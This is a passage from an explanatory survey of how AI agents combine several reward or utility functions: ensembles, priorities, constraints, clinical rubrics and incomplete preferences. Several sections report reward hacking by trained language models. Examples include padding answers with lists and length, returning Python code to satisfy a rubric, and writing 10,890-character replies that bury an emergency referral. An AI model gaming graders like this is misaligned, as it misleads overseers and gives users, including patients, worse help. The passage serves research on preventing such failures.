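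The formula also doesn't show that caution is right. The same paper uses a Bayesian argument with no adversary to derive an optimistic version, β log E[exp(r/β)], in which disagreement raises the score. The pessimism comes from assuming an adversary, which is reasonable to the extent that training selects for the models' errors.

### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a setting where they could measure the true reward. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label pairs of responses. They then trained five much smaller models on the labels, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

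The first experiments used best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the agent keeps the one with the highest score. When labels were noisy and n was as high as 12,500, the mean led to reward hacking, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

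When they trained the language model on the scores instead, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered performance considerably.

This setting probably made the ensembles look better than they would elsewhere, because the experimenters flipped labels at random and the noise gave the five models no common bias to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used preference data from human annotators and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and turned each into a reward model five times. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models built from different language models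 disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

The more varied ensembles did better. In a summarisation task, summaries selected with a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five reward models built on the same original model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five built on different ones raised it to 90%. The rule for combining scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, the minimum was generally worse, and cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller models on summarisation.

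Some of the failures would have happened under any rule for combining the reward models' scores. After training on the helpfulness ensemble, about half the language model's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every reward model in the ensemble gave high scores to outputs with these features, so even the lowest score was high. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the responses far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

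### Errors that every model shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every model gives a response 3, the response may be worth 3, or it may be worth 1 while every model overrates it by 2. The scores are the same and the disagreement is zero either way, so a rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as a checked answer.

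Adding more models doesn't help much either. If each of J models has errors with variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten models reduce the variance to 0.55σ², but a hundred reduce it only to 0.505σ². In one of Afrin and Shihab's measurements, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

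Training then magnifies any remaining error. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) start from the standard result that the best solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score ÷ strength of the drift penalty), up to a common factor. If the strength is 0.5 and one of ten averaged reward models overrates a response by 2, the average is 0.2 too high and the response becomes about 1.5 times too likely relative to other responses. If all ten models overrate it by 2, it becomes about 55 times too likely. They prove that as more reward models are averaged, training approaches the ideal result if the models' errors are unbiased, but reward hacking persists if the models share their errors.

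In recent tests, the cautious rules did little better than the mean. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, then used scores from five judges to choose one answer per problem. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum and the variance penalty, and 7.5% for the best single judge. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%, and the differences between the rules were tiny compared with that shortfall. The language model solved only 3% of the problems on an ordinary attempt, and stronger models might give a different result.

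Cautious rules also work well only if disagreement is a good guide to error. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ensembles with other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that no method was consistently best. The underlying model's size and prior training mattered more than the method. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that existing methods, including ensembles, were generally better than no uncertainty estimate but performed inconsistently across datasets.

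### Good answers that judges doubt

The response with eight scores of 2 and two of −2 may be excellent. If the eight models are right, a cautious agent is wrong to prefer a mediocre response that every model scores 0. This happens under the exact formula whenever β is below about 1.44. The mistake is most likely with unusual responses, because reward models were trained on few like them and are more likely to disagree.

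Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured this kind of loss in 814 training runs. They trained two language models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if a judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. A lenient judge accepted too many wrong answers, so models trained with it never learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance made the judges stricter, until each accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic and still rejected it, because the threshold was above 98%.

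The training questions included twelve capitals of former states that the Llama model answered correctly, and the strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, the model abstained on 98% of the former capitals it could name before, on questions that weren't in the training set. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital 94% of the time, so training hadn't erased the answers. Random rejections that made the model abstain equally often overall made it abstain on 50% of these capitals, so strictness explains part of the loss, and the judge's uncertainty about this kind of question explains the rest.

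A panel of judges didn't solve the problem. Judges from different laboratories flagged the same answers as doubtful, and with a majority vote of five, set to the same strictness, the two models refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals that they could answer. Agreement among the untrained model's own answers worked much better. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from that model and rewarded the most common one if at least 20 agreed. Models trained this way refused only 9% and 11% of these questions. On average, they scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained with an answer key. The method needed a stricter threshold in one of six settings, where the model was overconfident.

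Banerjee and Gopalan propose a gentler method, which leaves an uncertain response's score unchanged but penalises changes to its probability more heavily during training. In their solution, training multiplies the starting probability by exp(score ÷ (β × variance)), so a large variance pulls the factor towards 1, whether the score is high or low. The agent therefore stays close to its starting behaviour where its reward estimates are uncertain.

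They prove that a closely related policy is less likely than an ordinary one to end up worse than the starting policy. In a simulation with 1,000 possible responses and very uneven uncertainty, both methods earned an average reward of about 4.64, but the standard deviation was 0.04 for the cautious method and 0.13 for the ordinary one. The cautious method can still miss out on reward when the estimates happen to be accurate. The proof assumes that errors average out to zero and are independent across responses, so its guarantee doesn't cover a habit that every reward model overrates.

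### When two sources contradict each other

Sometimes an agent has only two estimates of the reward, each confident and based on a different kind of evidence. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from her words infers that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices infers that she prefers cake. She may have said she wanted toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but keep giving in.

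The textbook method multiplies the probabilities that the two sources give to each candidate reward function. This works if both sources model Alice well. If one is confidently wrong, every candidate gets a very low probability from at least one source, and the rescaled result may be meaningless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend that the agent instead consider a broader range of candidates, keep its options open and ask for clarification.

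How broad the range should be depends on how badly the sources may have failed. Suppose a kitchen robot can turn its one portion of flour into pasta, or into dough that can later become either cake or toast. One source scores cake at 3 and toast at 0, the other reverses these scores, and both score pasta at 1. Taking the minimum favours pasta, because cake and toast each have a minimum of 0. But if one of the sources is right, the robot should make dough and then ask Alice which she wants, because either answer leads to a dish worth 3.

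But each source may be wrong about its own favourite, and Alice may want neither cake nor toast. Pasta would then be the best dish, and making dough would rule it out. A robot that takes this possibility seriously should leave the flour alone until it has asked her. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested both cases in a small simulated kitchen. The methods that behaved well in one failed in the other, because a range of reward functions narrow enough to favour making dough excludes those that favour pasta.

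Their main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates an agent following each source, mixes the two behaviours in random proportions, and looks for reward functions that would explain each mixture. When both sources lead to the same behaviour, every function it finds leads to that behaviour too. They prove that following any of these functions earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two sources. A variant also mixes the sources feature by feature, so it can represent an Alice who wants neither cake nor toast, but it no longer guarantees matching behaviour when the sources agree.

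## Give one objective priority over the others

Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective can offset any loss on another. Many people reject this for certain failures. If a medical chatbot doesn't tell someone who describes heart attack symptoms to call an ambulance, good advice about diet doesn't make up for that omission. Designers can give the important objective a larger weight, or they can build the priority into the rule that combines the objectives.

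### Four forms of priority

- Strict ordering: The agent picks the option with the highest score on the first function and uses the second only to break ties.
- Constraint: The agent maximises one function among the options that reach a minimum level on the others.
- Veto: The agent adds up the scores, but an option that fails a particular test gets a total of zero.
- Conjunctive group: A set of criteria pays a reward only if the option meets every one of them.

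Strict ordering is also called lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries compare the second letters of two words only if the first letters match. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, in which a robot must obey orders unless obeying would harm a human.

The table applies each form to the four plans' 0-to-1 scores, with 0.5 as the minimum level.

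| Plan | Scores | Strict ordering, first function first | Constraint: maximise the first, second at least 0.5 | Veto: sum, or 0 if the second is below 0.5 | Group: pays 1 if both are at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, then 0 | excluded | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.6, then 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1 |
| C | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4, then 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0, then 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
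| Choice | | A | B | C | B |

No two plans tie on the first function, so under strict ordering the second function has no influence. The reverse order would pick D. The constraint and the veto both rule out A. The constraint then picks B because it gives no credit for exceeding the minimum, while the veto picks C because it still counts the full sum for every plan that passes. The conjunctive group works like maximin with pass-or-fail scores.

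Strict ordering and constraints don't need a common unit, because neither adds one function to another. A constraint does need a minimum level, and that number can affect the choice as much as a weight. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the choice from B to C, and raising it above 0.8 changes it to D. A veto still needs a common unit for the options that pass. It also gives options that fail a score of zero, which works only if zero is a bad score. If totals can be negative, failing the test can raise an option's score from −2 to 0.

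### Strict ordering and small risks

Strict ordering satisfies every premise of Harsanyi's theorem except the axiom that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be outweighed. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Hausner's 1954 proof that if an agent's preferences satisfy the other axioms of expected utility, expected utility can still represent them, but each outcome's utility is a list of numbers that the agent compares in order.

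They then add an axiom called Safety First, under which any gamble with some chance of an unsafe outcome is worse than any gamble with none. The agent therefore starts by comparing how likely each gamble is to be safe. Only if the probabilities are equal does it compare how good the results would be if nothing went wrong.

This rule can make an agent give up a large gain in the second objective for a tiny gain in the first. Suppose one plan cures a disease with a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, and another achieves nothing with a risk that is lower by one in a trillion. An agent that puts avoiding disaster first picks the second plan. Estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so the second objective may never affect a decision, and a tiny error in the risk estimate can decide which plan the agent picks. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict ordering suits only objectives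 that cannot be traded off, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

A designer can create more ties by treating all scores above a threshold as equal. With a threshold of 0.4 on the first function, A, B and C tie, so the agent chooses C because it scores highest of the three on the second function. Training an agent to follow such an ordering is difficult. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that earlier methods lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal, and it proposes fixes for many cases.

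A weighted sum can imitate strict ordering if the important function changes only in large steps. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses this to design an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. It has five utility functions, in order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing its task. Truthfulness scores 1 or −1, so a lie costs twice its weight. Avoiding side effects scores between −1 and 0, and the task between −B and B. A lie therefore never pays if

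2 × truth weight > side-effect weight + 2B × task weight

With B = 10 and weights of 22, 21 and 1, a lie loses 44 points and can gain at most 41. Side effects are harder to handle because some are small. If the smallest one scores −0.01, the side-effect weight must be more than 2,000 times the task weight to rule it out. If side effects can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight rules them all out.

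Even with large weights, a sum lets a small, certain gain on the task outweigh a small risk to the priority objective, which a strict ordering would never allow. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 44 points lowers the expected total by only 0.044, so any certain gain larger than that outweighs it. For most purposes, this seems to be an advantage of the sum.

### How a constraint turns back into a weighted sum

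Developers often enforce constraints in training with an adjustable penalty. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write the standard form for one constraint as

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − allowed cost)

Suppose a constraint limits how often a model may break a rule. After each round of training, the penalty weight λ rises if the model breaks the rule more often than allowed and falls if the model breaks it less often. But for any fixed λ, the allowed rate only adds a constant to the objective, so the agent is maximising a weighted sum of the reward and the rate of rule-breaking.

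For the constraint in the table, the score is the first function plus λ × (second function − 0.5). When λ is zero, the agent picks A. A falls below the minimum on the second function, so λ rises. When λ passes 0.75, the agent switches to C, which exceeds the minimum, so λ falls and the agent goes back to A. It never picks B. At λ = 0.75, the weights have the same ratio as at w = 4/7, where A and C tied under the plain weighted sum.

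If the agent spends three-eighths of its rounds on A and five-eighths on C, it averages 0.625 on the first function and exactly 0.5 on the second. That meets the constraint on average and beats B. But training has to stop at some point, and the final policy will either break the constraint or score lower on the first function than necessary.

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, observed such swings when they trained a simulated walker to stay below a height limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. Their method damps the swings by replacing each update with twice the current one minus the previous one. They prove that the final policy converges under this method in a simplified setting, and it also converged in their experiments.

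For some constraints, no fixed set of weights can ensure that an agent meets them. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible at a point between them. The robot succeeds if it chooses at random between the two moves available at each step. This policy is optimal only if the weights are equal, but with equal weights, staying in one region forever is just as good. The paper's solution is to keep adjusting the weights while the robot operates, so that it leaves one region when it has neglected the other.

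GRPO usually adds the rewards and then standardises the total. Girgis and colleagues show that, as a result, raising one penalty also changes how much weight training gives to the reward and the other constraints. Standardising each part before adding them, as *GDPO* does, improved adherence to the constraints in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

### When a clinical checklist rewards worse advice

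The most detailed evidence against letting criteria offset one another comes from medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions. The reward was the weighted share of each question's rubric criteria that the judge considered met.

The researchers then scored the answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

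The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of those criteria was to avoid a referral so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care.

The incentive comes from adding up the scores for each criterion. Meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, its share of the total weight, however hard it is to satisfy. A correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care may add the same amount as a reminder to drink water, which the model can include with almost no effort. The researchers measured this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it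 by only 0.9. A paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the effect of deleting the key advice was no larger than the judge's noise.

Several other explanations fit the results less well:

- Length: Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1.
- The weights: Tripling the weights of critical criteria, and reducing those of needless ones, left it at 25.3.
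- The data: Training the model to copy example answers from the same data collection, without a reward, raised it to 66.3.
- The drift penalty: A weak one left appropriateness between 25.8 and 27.9. A strong one brought it back to 49.3, but coverage then rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned little.
- The judge: The main evaluator was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came from a different family than the judge used in training. A third family's model, GPT-5.6-luna, also found a large fall, from 33.7 to 14.4.

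The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. An evaluator from the training judge's family measured a loss of 8 points instead of 28. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale up to 1, close to the 0.65 among physicians themselves, so the physicians' criteria leave much room for disagreement. But when the two main evaluators compared answers without a rubric, both favored the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they picked a winner.

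### Paying only for complete groups

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency and explaining the likely causes. A group pays only if the answer meets all its criteria:

reward = Σ (group weight × product of its 0-or-1 scores) ÷ Σ group weights

This changes what each criterion is worth. If p is the probability of meeting a criterion, and the model meets the criteria independently, raising p for one of them increases the expected reward at the rate

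(group weight ÷ total weight) × product of p for the other criteria in the group

Suppose three criteria together carry 30 of 100 points. With an equally weighted sum, meeting one more criterion always adds 10 points. If the model gets the 30 points only when it meets all three, meeting one more adds about 24 points on average when it meets each of the other two 90% of the time, but only 0.3 points when it meets each of them 10% of the time. The model therefore gains much more from completing a nearly finished group than from meeting isolated criteria.

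ProRubric also ends each group's description with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's reward whatever else the answer contains. In the edit tests, naming an item under ProRubric added only 2.2 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points, though it had carried no penalty under the sum.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
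| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the aggregation rule caused part of the loss. It is weaker evidence that all-or-nothing scoring matters, because partial credit did about as well, and so did a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score. None of these three versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

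ProRubric still ended far below the untrained model on appropriateness. It adds the groups' scores together, so extra material can still raise the total, and answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The problem also varies by subject. In writing tasks, training on a plain sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. On a benchmark of research questions, where breadth is part of the goal, ProRubric scored slightly lower than training on the plain sum.

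### Vetoes for exploited criteria

A designer can't forbid a loophole before anyone has found it. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, therefore add vetoes during training. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring response to a prompt with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the response earned its score by exploiting a criterion, the judge either rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that acts as a veto. The reward is then

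share of criteria met × (1 if the response passes every veto, otherwise 0)

In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only that the output be a script. The model returned Python code. The judge then added a veto requiring a broadcast script rather than a computer program. If a response like this met ten of eleven criteria and failed only the new one, averaging would give it 0.91, but the veto would give it 0.

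Treating the new criteria as ordinary ones made the trained model slightly worse on all three benchmarks. On InfoBench, which tests instruction following, it scored 80.8 instead of 82.9. Li and colleagues warn that vetoes also magnify mistakes. Stronger models agreed with 95% of the decisions the judge made with the reference answers, but only 65% of those it made without them. The model trained on the less reliable decisions scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 from ordinary rubric training without vetoes.

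Other methods differ in how much of the reward they cancel. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), where models answer questions about images, a confirmed violation cancels credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria. In *GDPO*, the model loses only the easier reward, and only if the harder one does not pass a threshold. This improved performance on the harder objective more than giving that objective a larger weight did.

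### When almost every response fails

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a veto or a conjunctive group when every response in a sample fails, because the rewards are then identical. Suppose a response must meet 20 criteria and has an independent 86% chance of meeting each one. It meets all 20 about 5% of the time, so all the responses in a sample of eight fail about two-thirds of the time. In the single-group version of ProRubric, rewards were identical within 63% to 66% of samples.

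Hard rules also turn a judge's doubt into an all-or-nothing result. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a softer rule for criteria that depend on others. Credit for using evidence, for instance, should shrink if the facts are wrong. With one prerequisite, the adjusted score is

score × (p + (1 − p) × r)

where p is the probability that the response meets the prerequisite and r is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. Suppose a response scores 0.9 for its use of evidence, but the judge gives its facts only a 40% chance of being right. With r = 0.2, the adjusted score is 0.47. A hard gate that requires at least 50% would give 0.

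A Qwen model trained with hard gates averaged 64.0 across three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for a plain weighted sum and 72.6 for the softer rule. A Llama model showed the same pattern. Hard groups did help in the clinical study, but mainly on criteria not used in training, and partial credit worked about as well there.

### Deciding what comes first

Someone also has to choose the priorities, and a poor choice is hard to offset later. Nayebi puts deference to humans above truthfulness and usefulness, but proves that an agent can accept every shutdown command and still do more harm than good in expectation. His proof that the design benefits people assumes that the human overseer always switches the agent off when letting it act would be worse.

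ProRubric leaves much of this choice to a language model, which sorts the criteria and writes the failure conditions. The automatic checks confirm that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, but not that the medical content is right. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the model created an emergency group with about a quarter of the total weight. One of the group's failure conditions was leaving out advice not to eat or drink. If that condition is applied literally, an answer that tells the patient to go to hospital immediately but doesn't mention fasting earns nothing for recognising the emergency.

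## Leave the functions unmerged, and whether trades can then drain the agent

An agent with no good grounds for choosing weights, scales or priorities can keep its utility functions separate and prefer one option to another only if the first scores higher on at least one function and lower on none. The four plans all lie on the Pareto boundary, so such an agent has no preference between any two of them. Economists call preferences with gaps like these incomplete.

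The standard objection to leaving the functions unmerged is that a trader can exploit the gaps in the agent's preferences to drain its resources. Whether this works depends mostly on what the agent does when its functions disagree and whether it plans ahead.

### What a set of functions can represent

One axiom of expected utility theory, completeness, requires an agent to compare any two gambles. It must either prefer one or be indifferent. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out what remains without it. If the preferences satisfy the other axioms, and the outcomes meet a technical condition that holds for any finite list, there is a set of utility functions such that

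gamble p is at least as good as gamble q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in the set

Like the Pareto test, this condition needs no common unit. Adding positively weighted sums of U and V to the set doesn't change the preferences, because if a gamble has higher expected utility than the alternative under both U and V, it also does under every such sum.

An earlier version with the same title, signed Manolo (2002), also proves that some single utility function agrees with every strict preference the agent has. An agent that maximised this function would never pick an option it considers worse than another available one. But the function also ranks options that the agent can't compare, so nobody could recover the original preferences from it. The dispute is therefore about whether the agent has to merge its functions, since it always can.

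Having no preference differs from being indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can't rank a career in the military against one as a priest. If the two were equally good to that person, a slightly higher military salary would make them prefer the military, but it doesn't. In the same way, raising C from (0.4, 0.8) to (0.41, 0.81) improves it without making it better than B.

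The agent still has to pick a plan. One rule permits any option that no other option beats, which allows all four plans. A stricter rule permits only options that rank first under at least one function in the set. That allows A and D, and C if the set includes the weighted sums, but never B.

Functions can also agree on which of two gambles is better while disagreeing about how their results compare. Suppose one gamble gives B on heads and C on tails. A second gives C on heads and B on tails, plus 0.01 on both functions either way. However the coin lands, the agent can't rank the two gambles' results. Some philosophers conclude that either choice is permissible. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must take the second gamble, because it offers the same chances of better outcomes. The condition above gives the same answer,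 since the second gamble has higher expected scores on both functions.

Requiring unanimity leaves many options unranked, but an agent that roughly knows the right weights can rank more of them. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) describes a compromise that Amartya Sen proposed in 1970. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, a question we can answer without an exact unit of well-being. His rule ranks one option above another if its weighted sum is higher for every weight in a plausible range. If the first function's weight is between 0.4 and 0.55, C beats all three other plans, so the agent can choose it without settling on a weight. B also beats A, but D remains unranked against both A and B.

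### Using only the rankings

An agent can also avoid needing a common unit by using only each function's ranking of the options. Under the Borda count, a voting rule, an option gets one point from each function for every option that the function ranks below it. With the four plans, the first function gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points to A, B, C and D, and the second gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3. Every plan totals 3 points, so the rule can't choose among them.

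Alamdari and colleagues avoid this by ranking all possible policies, including random mixtures. There are infinitely many policies, so they measure the share of all policies that a given policy beats according to one person's reward function. Multiplying that person's rewards by ten doesn't change the share. The share still reflects how large the gaps between outcomes are, because this affects how the person ranks the mixtures.

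Their version of the Borda count picks the policy with the largest total of these shares. An approval rule picks the policy that the most people place above a set share of the others, such as 90%. A third rule, max-quantile, picks the policy whose lowest share is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always reaches a share of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for every person. They also adapt a veto rule that lets a group of 60% of the people block a policy if they all prefer every policy in some set that contains more than 40% of all policies.

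They tested the rules in a simulation with five warehouses, where an inspector can visit one warehouse at a time to prevent incidents. In one version, five people each care about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten people each care about a random selection of warehouses. Their penalties for an incident also differ randomly in size. The table gives inequality between people on the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, and the geometric mean of their scores, which ranks policies in the same order as the Nash product. Both use scores rescaled to between 0 and 1.

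| Rule | Inequality, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Inequality, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Maximin | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The ranking rules did much better, but the test favoured them. The sum and maximin rules used raw rewards, which gave people with large penalties more influence, while the evaluation used rescaled scores. Alamdari and colleagues didn't test a sum of rescaled rewards, which might have done about as well. The results are therefore good evidence against adding raw rewards, but weak evidence that rankings are better than rescaling. The shares also depend on counting all policies equally, so duplicate options can change them, as they can change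 the results of some rescaling methods.

A trader can't exploit an agent that uses a ranking rule once to choose a policy and then sticks to it. The agent can become exploitable if it applies the rule afresh to each offer. With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, and majority votes can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

### A committee with vetoes

Incomplete preferences raise a subtler problem, because they contain no circle. Suppose an agent holds B, and a trader offers C for it. The agent ranks neither plan above the other, so it sees no harm in swapping. The trader then offers to swap C for a slightly worse version of B, at (0.58, 0.48). The agent can't rank these two either, so it swaps again. It now holds a plan that is worse than B on both functions.

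The agent's preferences allowed each of these swaps but didn't require either. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires an argument of this kind to show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The two swaps show only that a careless agent might do so.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes an agent that avoids being drained by trades. It works like a committee in which every member has a veto. One member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms. If the committee has a pepperoni pizza, the first member blocks a swap for mushroom, and if it has a mushroom pizza, the second blocks a swap for pepperoni. The committee therefore keeps whichever pizza it has, though it would accept one with both toppings.

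An agent like this accepts a swap only if no function's score falls. It refuses to exchange B for C, because the first function's score would drop from 0.6 to 0.4. Since no accepted swap lowers any score, no series of swaps can leave the agent worse off on any function. Wentworth argued that a committee with enough members can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite number of options. He also thought that a committee describes financial markets better than a single utility function does. Traders accept only deals that they expect to benefit from, and what the market will accept depends on how wealth is distributed among them.

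The veto that keeps the agent safe also gets it stuck. If it starts with nothing, at (0, 0), it accepts the first of the four plans it is offered and never trades it for another of the four. An agent that starts with A keeps it, even though A scores 0 on the second function. The agent can also miss gains that take more than one trade. Swapping B for C and then C for an improved B at (0.65, 0.55) would raise its score on both functions, but it refuses the first swap.

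### The case against subagents

Wentworth later decided that this flaw undermines the whole idea. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the committee's members would sign contracts waiving some of their vetoes, and that these contracts turn the committee into a maximiser of one utility function.

In their example, John and David share a pizza. David scores mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3, while John scores anchovy at 1, mushroom at 2 and pepperoni at 3. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So the pair can never go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

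Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, David averages 2 and John 1.5. If both waive their vetoes, David averages 2.5 and John 2.

The waivers have to balance. If the second situation is three times as common as the first, David gives up anchovy too often under full waivers, and his average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. The contract can fix this by using a random draw so that David waives his veto only a third of the time. The pair then get anchovy as often as before, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom in a quarter of cases. Each gains 0.25 on average.

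Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare either of them with a third. They show that if no such trio exists, a single utility function fits the preferences. An agent that keeps signing worthwhile contracts should therefore end up with one utility function. The discussion of Harsanyi's theorem showed that agents with different weights can miss trades that would help them all. This argument adds a reason to expect the agents to fix that themselves.

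The post lists several gaps in the argument. John and David must agree about which offers are likely and be able to bargain successfully over how to share the gains. The oddest assumption is that they think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this assumption fits a system if a designer, evolution or a training process shapes its preferences in advance.

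### Looking ahead instead of merging

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that an agent can avoid these losses without completing its preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, identifies which preferences a single utility function can represent, but it doesn't show that agents with other preferences lose anything.

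Thornley instead proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it turned down earlier. An agent that has swapped B for C has turned down B, so it refuses the slightly worse version of B. This policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, because it had no preference between C and the worse B. If the agent also looks ahead, it accepts the detour that the veto blocks, because it sees that swapping B for C will lead to the improved B.

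This challenges Wentworth and Lorell's argument. An agent that looks ahead doesn't need the contract, and a short-sighted agent never learns that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change itself. A designer who looks ahead could still change the short-sighted agent, but Thornley points out that this doesn't always help. Suppose the agent chooses between B and C. Half the time, choosing C would lead to an offer of an improved B, and half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of an improved C. If the agent chooses B with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Giving the agent a fixed preference for B or C therefore doesn't help, though the designer could remove the problem by teaching it to look ahead.

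Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned Thornley's policy into a general rule. The agent rules out any open plan that is worse than another open plan. Among the rest, it avoids plans that were worse than one of the others at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule in situations it understands never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proofs also cover choices that involve chance.

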